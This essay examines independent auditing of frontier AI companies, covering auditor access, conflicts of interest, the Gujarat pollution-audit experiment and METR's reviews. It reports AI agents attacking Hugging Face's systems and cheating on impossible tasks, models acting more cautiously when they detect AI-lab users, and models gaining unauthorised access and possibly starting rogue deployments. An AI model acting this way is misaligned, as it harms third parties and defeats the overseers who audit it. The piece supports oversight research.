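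Time matters as well as access. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They suggest that quick, query-based checks might suit a minor update, while white-box access and fuller information might suit a model with a large jump in abilities or a release that depends on the result. Even AAL-1 requires more access than an ordinary customer gets, since auditors see the model's written reasoning and word probabilities and can switch off some safeguards.

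Chiodo thinks the debate focuses too much on data. He told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. But he worries about Amodei's plan to place evaluators inside companies, because people who share an office and Friday drinks become friends, and friends are hard to criticise. Brundage and colleagues list embedded auditors as one way to monitor companies continuously, and note that American regulators already use them at large banks and nuclear power plants.

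### Protecting trade secrets

Casper and colleagues describe technical, physical and legal protections against leaks, through which competitors or criminals could obtain a model. The technical protection is a controlled connection that lets auditors run tests while the weights stay on the company's servers. Auditors could develop a test on a mock version of the model and then submit it to run on the real one. The physical protection is a secure room at the company where auditors work, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. The legal protection is a confidentiality agreement with penalties, as in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a bigger risk than auditors, because AI companies constantly recruit each other's researchers.

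However, some of the information that controlled connections return could allow a clever user to reconstruct parts of the model, so since 2024 researchers have put more work into special hardware such as trusted execution environments. These are sealed-off areas of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how an outsider can check what is running inside one. The chip produces a signed report containing a digital fingerprint of the software. The outsider checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the fingerprint matches the approved software, and that the report isn't a copy of an old one.

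*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies this to safety tests. The developer loads its model into the sealed area and the auditor loads the test. The test runs there, and the signed result goes into a public registry. This keeps the model's weights hidden from the auditor and the test questions hidden from the developer. The signature proves which test ran on which model, but not that the test was good.

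OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has tried a similar approach with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, though only on small models that weren't in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues say such tools need to become more efficient and less cumbersome before auditors can rely on them widely. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), another proposal for private audits in secure hardware, warns that attackers can still extract secrets from such hardware by measuring its timing or power use.

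A company could also use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical technique for proving a statement about its model without revealing anything else. This could in principle remove the need to trust the auditor for some claims, but it takes too much computing power for large models today. For now, secure rooms and confidentiality agreements are more practical, and other industries have long used them.

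### How ready the methods are

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that auditors could already carry out AAL-1 audits, and counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but were unsure of both dates.

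Research on auditing is also at an early stage, so an auditing profession would have little to build on. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, the review published in August 2026, screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 on audits of how the parts of an AI system work together. About two-thirds of the 58 put forward a concept or proposal rather than applying an existing method. Together they described more than 28 approaches and 33 qualities to measure. Most lacked an external, independent auditor, nearly three-quarters used an internal approach, and fewer than 5% cited an established standard. The reviewers covered only this type of audit. They ran their searches in November 2024 and looked mainly at academic work, so they will have missed recent progress and some of what companies do.

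Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University have tried their method on real systems. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, they prefer the word "assurance" because they want outsiders to help improve a system from its earliest stages, not only judge it at the end. Their framework has four parts: a chart of who is responsible for what, interview questions for each role, a grading scale and a report template. The assessor interviews everyone from executives to the people the system affects, collects data, code and documents, and then grades each stage from "lagging" to "industry-leading". Each stage gets separate grades for how the team worked and for what it produced. The overall grade also shows whether the assessor had enough access to judge.

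The researchers tested the framework on two systems. One tagged business documents at a large private firm, which had already abandoned it. The other was still in testing and was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. The researchers interviewed four people at the firm and found that its leaders had pushed for the tool largely to show that they were doing something with AI, though there was little evidence that it would work. The leaders hadn't properly consulted the intended users, and ended up with a tool that "no one was asking for". An early outside check might have saved the firm the cost of building it. The researchers also interviewed seven people at the agency. One of them, a user of the system, wanted to know how it would affect people in need of housing but had no way to find out.

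A test of the model alone would have missed these useful findings. But the pilots covered only half of the framework, because the researchers didn't collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation. The researchers also ran the pilots themselves, so they couldn't show that other assessors would reach the same grades. Six outside experts mostly found the framework clear and comprehensive, though one thought it less suited to general-purpose AI, the kind that frontier companies build. Another couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with volunteering for such a check.

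Audit methods may also struggle to keep up with the models. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who appears to be asking. According to Krywko, the researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user, but newer models' reasoning no longer does. These findings weaken one of the main arguments for queries, that they show how a system behaves in ordinary use. Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that sampling past conversations won't reveal new problems before they happen.

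The amount of evidence is growing too. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it had about 1,300 transcripts to read, many millions of words or word fragments long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 using AI to analyse them and still had doubts about how far to trust the results. That amount is within the estimated price range for an entire AAL-1 audit.

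Few people can audit an AI company. Chiodo says an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, and Kahn notes that AI companies often hire away people with the right skills. Brundage proposes building mixed teams from audit firms, security testers, safety nonprofits and universities. Brundage and colleagues also suggest training academics, including graduate students, who already have many of the technical skills. Some of those students will hope to work for the companies they audit, so the profession would need rules about moving between auditing and AI companies.

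## Who should choose and pay the auditor?

An AI company that commissions an audit is the auditor's customer. If the auditor finds serious faults, the company can hire someone else next year, and other companies may learn which auditors are difficult. Even without a bribe, an auditor who wants to stay in business has a reason to narrow a test or soften the wording of a finding.

An audit firm can lose money by reporting honestly on a company that chooses its own auditor. Suppose the firm expects to earn $5 million in profit from one AI company over the next five years, and a critical report would raise its chance of losing that work by 40 percentage points. Publishing that report would cost the firm $2 million on average. If a false report had a 2% chance of being discovered, the penalty would have to reach $100 million to cancel out the financial benefit of lying. If someone repeated enough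 of the auditor's tests to raise that chance to 20%, a $10 million penalty would be enough. If the company had no say in who audited it, the firm would not lose business by being honest.

### Enron and the accountants

Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, audited the energy company Enron and also sold it consulting. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen, whose staff had shredded Enron documents, collapsed the next year.

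Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It created a private, nonprofit overseer, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The act also bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and makes a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years.

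Several of these rules could carry over to AI. A firm that designed an AI company's safety controls shouldn't audit them, for the same reason that Andersen shouldn't have sold consulting to Enron. AI companies could also let independent directors choose the auditor. An overseer with the power to fine auditors would be harder to copy, because it would need detailed standards to enforce, which don't yet exist for frontier AI.

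But under Sarbanes-Oxley, companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, had testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly. Congress didn't adopt the idea, according to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In every market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly, so they helped to set up one where it didn't.

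### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire an auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. To keep auditors honest, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify auditors who cheated, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but taking the measurements at a typical plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking them all.

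Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year trial that covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly placed 233 plants under new rules, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
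- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Towards the end of the trial, the colleges repeated readings at a sample of plants in both groups. Where plants had hired their own auditors, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspicious. Across all the pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

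The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants under the new rules. This is strong evidence that the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures the typical spread of readings). The estimate is sensitive to a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings lowers it to 0.11. Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely took severe action over small breaches, but threatened to close the plant or cut off its power more than 70% of the time when a reading was over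 ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought a benefit of $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They also couldn't separate the effects of the four parts, which they think depend on each other. A central pool would achieve little if plants could still pick a lenient auditor, and higher pay without repeat checks would let an auditor take the money without doing better work. But the readings that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus itself helped.

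### Would it work for AI?

AI auditors have the same conflict of interest and the same opportunity to slant a result. A second team can repeat a pollution reading with the same equipment ten days later, and could rerun a test of an AI model if the company had kept that version and its settings. But there is no equivalent way to remeasure a judgment that the company's safety governance is adequate. A bonus for accuracy would reward the parts of an audit that someone can recheck, and might draw effort away from the rest.

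The market for frontier AI audits is also much smaller. In the first year of the trial, 42 audit firms worked in Gujarat, while only a few organisations can assess a frontier AI company. A new auditor assigned by lottery each year would spend much of that year learning how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has a lot to learn about each client.

A central pool would also leave companies with some hold over their auditors. Evaluators need a company's cooperation to see anything beyond its public product, and the company may not invite back an evaluator who publishes a harsh report. Some organisations are less exposed to this risk. In the discussion under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, someone at Redwood Research wrote that losing its official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential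 threat".

The finding about honesty probably applies to AI better than the finding about pollution. Honest reporting depended on the auditors' incentives and on repeatable measurements, and at least some AI tests are repeatable. The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that could cut off a factory's electricity. Most frontier AI companies face no comparable threat, so honest reports might change their behaviour very little.

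### Disclosing financial ties

Disclosure is the easiest remedy for conflicts of interest. On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord in which large AI companies agreed to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts, so two companies could keep the same promise with checks of very different quality. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial ties before they start and to face independent reviews of their work. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these questions open.

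The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has written a disclosure standard called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman finds several loopholes in it. Its employment question covers only jobs that evaluation staff hold with the AI company or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, so it misses pending job offers and jobs they have recently left. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks about interests from the previous 48 months. On one assessment of Anthropic, the form correctly recorded "No" for simultaneous employment even though an evaluator was discussing a job with the company. AEF-1 also allows a competitor to own a stake in an evaluator, as long as the evaluator discloses it. Anthropic invested in the research company Goodfire in 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors.

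The main weakness of disclosure is that it leaves the conflict in place, and readers have to work out how much to discount the findings. Two American heart associations go further when they write medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to a company whose product competes with one under discussion may join the debate but can't vote on the recommendation.

Some rules ban particular ties between auditors and AI companies. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that AI companies shouldn't own or govern the evaluators who work inside them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. It also asks for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. That last condition matters most, because if the company can decline to renew the contract, even an ordinary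 fee depends on the findings.

An evaluator can refuse companies' money, as METR does, but then someone else has to pay. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many of the Forum's members grew on donations linked to effective altruism, a movement focused on how to do the most good with limited resources. Some donors may have stakes in AI companies, and AEF-1 doesn't require evaluators to disclose them. A donor is less likely than a client to demand a particular result, but may still influence which risks an evaluator studies.

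### Cooling-off periods and limits on shopping

A cooling-off period makes people wait before they move between an AI company and its auditor. This weakens the temptation to please a future employer and stops people from judging their own recent work, but it also shuts out some of the people who know the most. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. AI companies and safety officials replied to such concerns that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that former employees are well suited to evaluating models. A narrower rule would let former employees work as evaluators straight away, but not on their former employer.

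Waiting periods don't deal with personal ties. A lead outside investigator of the incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. An evaluator can disclose a marriage or withdraw from a case, but the field is so small that there may be few others who can take over.

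Limiting a company's freedom to shop for auditors can ease an auditor's fear of dismissal. An AI company could be required to sign a contract for several years, name every auditor it approached, and explain why it dropped one. American public companies already have to report a change of auditor and any recent disagreements with the old one. But a long contract can also trap a company with an incompetent auditor, or give the two sides time to become too friendly. Compulsory rotation solves that problem but lets the company look for a lenient replacement again. Gujarat had compulsory rotation before the experiment, and its plants could still choose the next auditor.

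### A clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists proposed in September 2026 that Congress create a federal clearinghouse to accredit AI auditors, oversee them and assign them to audits, so that companies would not choose their own. Companies that opted in would pay fees to finance the system, which is also meant to help new audit firms enter the market. Like the Gujarat reform, the proposal combines neutral assignment with shared funding. Adding repeat checks would make the two more similar, and the Gujarat results suggest the checks would be worth paying for.

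The biggest weakness is that joining is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can stay out unless a law, an insurer or its customers make it join. Neutral assignment might also send a company an auditor who lacks the right expertise, and anyone who wanted to influence AI audits would need to lobby only one organisation.

Another difficulty is that the clearinghouse would answer to the government, so a president who could pressure an agency that tests models could presumably also pressure the clearinghouse that chooses the testers. This weakens the Federation's case for having agencies oversee private auditors rather than do all the testing themselves. The Federation bases that case on recent Supreme Court decisions, which it argues have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies.

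Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes a pooled fund that would set eligibility rules for assessors and approve their methods. Its precedent is the AI Safety Fund, which the independent Meridian Institute initially ran. Independent management can ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling their money. Such a fund could start sooner than a federal body, but voluntary contributors could threaten to leave if they disliked the results.

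### Accreditation and training

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes checking AI systems as fragmented and largely ad hoc work. Accreditation would give buyers some assurance that an auditor is competent, and an accreditor could expel auditors who cheat. Training would increase the supply of auditors. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* quotes a warning of a "substantial gap" between the demand for experts in responsible AI and the number ready to do the work, and calls for more investment in training students. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California has taken a step in this direction with a registry of AI evaluators.

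Training auditors takes years, and an entry requirement can keep out good small auditors along with bad ones. Strict requirements introduced now might also lock in methods that soon look primitive. Desai adds that if audits become too expensive, smaller AI developers won't be able to take part. Accreditation alone also does little about the conflict of interest. Gujarat's auditors had the required degrees and certificates, but many still reported false readings.

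### Government auditors

Public employees don't need repeat business from the companies they inspect. The European think tank interface wants governments to support private assessors with grants and competitions, and to consider building up their own evaluation bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. A government body could also have legal powers to demand access, which no private evaluator has.

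Taxpayers would pay for government auditors, whose salaries would have to compete with those at AI companies. These auditors may also hope to work in the industry later, so cooling-off periods would still be useful. The political risk is greater than with private auditors, because a government that wants its country's AI companies to beat foreign competitors has its own reason to overlook problems. Curi reports that the White House prefers to let the industry find ways to police itself.

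Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese AI companies review each other's models. Rivals have the expertise and no wish to flatter one another, but they have reasons to exaggerate each other's faults and steal each other's secrets.

### Grading independence on three dimensions

All these remedies concern people and money. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* argues that such remedies are not enough when AI agents do some of the auditing. It grades the audit of an AI agent from 0 to 3 on each of three dimensions.

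| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What technology do the two sides share? | Who could have falsified the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model, version and tools | The agent, which supplies its own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Different versions of the model, but shared tools or hosting | The agent's provider or operator, who could alter the logs |
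| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service; the models and tools come from different makers | The provider, but only before outsiders witness the signed record |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI component, or the auditor uses fixed checks that anyone can rerun | Only someone who can break into the sealed hardware that produced it |

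The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because somebody who wants an undeserved pass needs only one weak point. An audit gets a 0 if the auditor uses the same model as the audited system and relies on that system's account of itself, even if a regulator appoints the auditor. If the auditor won't say which model it uses, its grade for shared technology can't exceed 1.

An AI auditor is less useful if it shares a model with the agent it audits, because two copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the agent and the auditor each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss the same fault 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of the time. If they always miss the same faults, both miss a fault 10% of the time, and the auditor catches nothing the agent missed. In general, the probability that both miss a fault is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is each one's miss rate and ρ is the correlation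 between their misses.

Using models from different makers only partly solves this. In one study, nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.44. With that correlation, about 5% of faults would get past both the agent and the auditor. The judges were scoring text, though, and the correlation between models in an audit might be higher or lower.

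The proposal applies the scale to an imaginary agent that checks invoices against purchase orders. An internal audit team catches 5.9% of the missed faults of two kinds and none of two other kinds when it uses a second agent from the same model family and logs that the provider could alter. An outside firm with different technology and tamper-evident records catches 84% on average. An internal team with that same technology and evidence catches 56%, more than the 29% caught by an outside firm that uses the audited agent's model family.

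These percentages are calculated from assumptions, not measured. For example, the calculation assumes that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it finds, an outside firm 90%, and an auditor appointed by a regulator all of them. It therefore can't show how much it matters who pays the auditor, and the Gujarat experiment is much better evidence on that question. The lowest-grade rule is also debatable, because a 2 for control and a 2 for evidence don't necessarily represent the same amount of protection. The proposal warns that a badly designed audit with a high grade provides only "well-attested irrelevance", since the grade doesn't show whether the auditor asked the right questions.

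Conflict-of-interest forms miss that auditors can depend on technology from the companies they audit. Auditors increasingly need AI to get through all the evidence, and the most capable models come from a few companies that they may have to audit. An auditor examining OpenAI could use Anthropic's models instead, but would then depend on a product made by OpenAI's competitor.

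## What have outside reviews of frontier AI companies achieved?

METR takes no payment from the companies it reviews, but it can get internal access only with their permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have all voluntarily given it access since 2025, and METR's published reviews show how much outsiders can learn on terms the companies accept.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face's computer systems, though they had not been assigned to do so. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research who worked for METR under contract. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the terms they worked under.

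The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions. They could ask which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they collaborated, and whether they concealed anything. These six questions closely match ones that METR had proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators' evidence suggests that it had. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the way the tasks require, and an impossible task drives agents to look for ways to cheat.

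Many other questions were outside the investigation's scope. OpenAI chose the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the last week of it. According to OpenAI, agents had shown related misbehaviour in training since May and continued to compromise its infrastructure after 13 July, but the investigators could not examine either. They also could not assess the extent of the security breach or OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes.

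The reviewers spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. Their main evidence was a set of transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. They analysed these using OpenAI's models, with a limit on how many tokens (words or word fragments) they could process per minute.

| Visit | Dates in 2026 | Transcripts available | Limit per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 29–31 July | About 285 | 40 million tokens |
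| Second | 5–6 August | About 285 | 180 million tokens |
| Third | 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 400 million tokens |

OpenAI had planned only the first visit. It had picked the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and the investigators pointed out in their drafts that this left gaps. OpenAI then invited them back and eventually supplied transcripts from the vast majority of the agents involved. To check how complete the larger set was, the investigators checked 100 randomly chosen records of agent activity against the transcripts and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity.

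The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request data from OpenAI but couldn't search its systems themselves. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had since deactivated, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore couldn't test whether that model would misbehave again under different instructions.

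They took no fee, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at roughly $400,000.

### Delegating the reading to AI

Most of the transcripts were very long. If they averaged two million words, one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 87 years to read them all. The investigators had AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, and the agents wrote well over a thousand pages about the transcripts.

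The investigators checked as much of the analysis agents' work as they could, and found mistakes. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One described plainly malicious conduct without making clear that it was malicious.

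GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models behind the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have caught it. Using it would earn the lowest grade for shared technology on the scale in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* OpenAI might not have let a competitor's model read its confidential transcripts. Running a model with downloadable weights on OpenAI's own computers could have avoided both problems, though such models are less capable.

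The investigators say they needed AI to do the work in the time available, and they are surely right. But with months instead of days, they could have read far more of the evidence themselves.

### Who had the last word

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version, to protect its intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted.

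The investigators admit in a footnote that they were concerned their report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They write that this concern affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and talks over redactions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

One critic, in an online discussion of the report, argued that these terms ruled out real independence. OpenAI could redact the text, and if it disliked the result, it could refuse access next time or stop providing free credits. The critic thought OpenAI got the good publicity of an independent investigation without facing real scrutiny. The critic wanted outsiders to have the same kind of access as the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and said that if AI companies won't grant it voluntarily, the law could require them to after a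 serious enough incident. Other people objected that three investigators were too few and the questions too narrow, and one thought the investigators should have withdrawn publicly when they couldn't see how the misbehaviour began.

The investigators viewed the terms more favourably. OpenAI had widened their access when they pointed out gaps, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and brought them in during its own investigation. They called the exercise "an excellent precedent".

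OpenAI does seem to have been generous, but the critics are right that it didn't have to be. If it had refused the second and third visits, the investigators would have had to publish what they could learn from 285 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen, or publish nothing. The terms probably did more to limit what the investigators could say than to make them say anything false. Readers can therefore trust the reported findings more than they can trust that nothing was left out.

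### Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, answered written questions and let METR interview its staff. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Two months later, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about the risk of AI automating research and development. In both 2026 reviews, METR expected Anthropic to update its public report in line with changes METR had reviewed. This suggests that an outside reviewer can get a company to argue its case more carefully, though a better-argued report doesn't by itself make a model safer.

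In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that raised the company's rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developer didn't intend. That October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the new rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

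The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk from its models was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on a belief that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training would have stopped a more capable model from causing harm. Their conclusion therefore becomes less reassuring each time Anthropic trains a more capable model.

Jurkovic and colleagues were much less impressed by the evidence. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. If a dangerous model would probably have received the same rating, the rating is weak evidence of whether a model is dangerous.

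METR's reviewers had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without their review, people who read only the public report wouldn't have known that they were trusting the monitoring too much.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments. An unused veto can still influence what a reviewer writes, but METR was frank in this review.

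### More access, less to publish

In November 2026 METR published two more reviews, this time based on extensive non-public data from Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

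The companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

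One comparison between a company's public and private reports did become public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic was less sure. Its best estimate was just under two, and although it suspected this was too high rather than too low, it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public statement was not false, but it sounded more certain than the company was, and only someone who had read both versions could have pointed this out.

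METR's reviewers could publish their whole text in October, but they had read only one company document. They had seen far more in November, though the public had to take most of that evidence on trust. Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, because the best evidence of how fast a company's research is moving is also what its competitors most want. A second reviewer, bound by the same confidentiality, could read the redacted evidence and say whether it supports the first reviewer's conclusions. This would resemble the repeat readings that kept Gujarat's pollution auditors honest.

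Amodei has compared evaluators such as METR, which he wants to embed in AI companies, to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority there that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would treat some such ties as disqualifying.

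The criticisms METR published in October are evidence against the suspicion that friendship has kept it from speaking out. But Gyges's point about authority still applies. A bank supervisor can order changes, and the bank can't dismiss it. METR can advise Anthropic and publish its conclusions, but it can't make the company do anything.

### Four companies at once

A review of one company can't show whether its problems are unusual. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. It wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without the company's knowledge or permission. Outsiders seldom get to study this risk, because it can arise with models that a company has not yet released or even announced.

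METR assessed both what the agents could do and what they were inclined to do. It judged their abilities partly with eight open-ended challenge tasks, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure (METR, 2026). To judge their inclinations, it collected real incidents and rated each one by how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond what its user wanted and how deceptive it had been. METR also placed a researcher, David Rein, inside Anthropic to look for weaknesses that a model could exploit.

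According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded that AI models had the means, motive and opportunity to start minimal rogue deployments at all four companies. This doesn't mean that any model had done so. But because the conclusion covers four competitors, no company can dismiss the problem as somebody else's. The companies also seem to have accepted the report's publication, since METR states that they redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

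### The call to find root causes

The risk report documented dozens of incidents, and a much bigger one, the Hugging Face attack, soon followed. In late July METR proposed a standard response, which The Decoder summarises. AI companies would log every case of misbehaviour by their agents and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Investigators would try to establish what motivated the behaviour and how training and the conditions of use had produced those motives. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work, or at least review it.

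A root-cause investigation matters because a company can block one form of misbehaviour without removing the underlying tendency. Suppose an agent cheats on a test because its training rewarded passing by any means. Closing the loophole it used will stop that method, but the agent may look for another on its next task. If the agent cheated only because it misunderstood a badly written instruction, rewriting the instruction may be enough. The transcripts of a single incident are often not enough to tell which explanation is right, so researchers may need to rerun the model under changed conditions or examine how the company trained it.

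The Hugging Face investigation began within days of this proposal but left out its central questions. The agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it fit a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI may have had good reasons, since details of how it trains its models are among its most valuable secrets. Still, the investigators could describe one week in detail but could not say how likely something similar is to happen again.

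### What happened inside the companies

Preparing for an outside review can uncover problems before the reviewers have read anything. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a fourth incident in a set that the scan had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts, used its Claude model to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious. Anthropic might have noticed the gap eventually, but it had not done so before publishing its findings in July.

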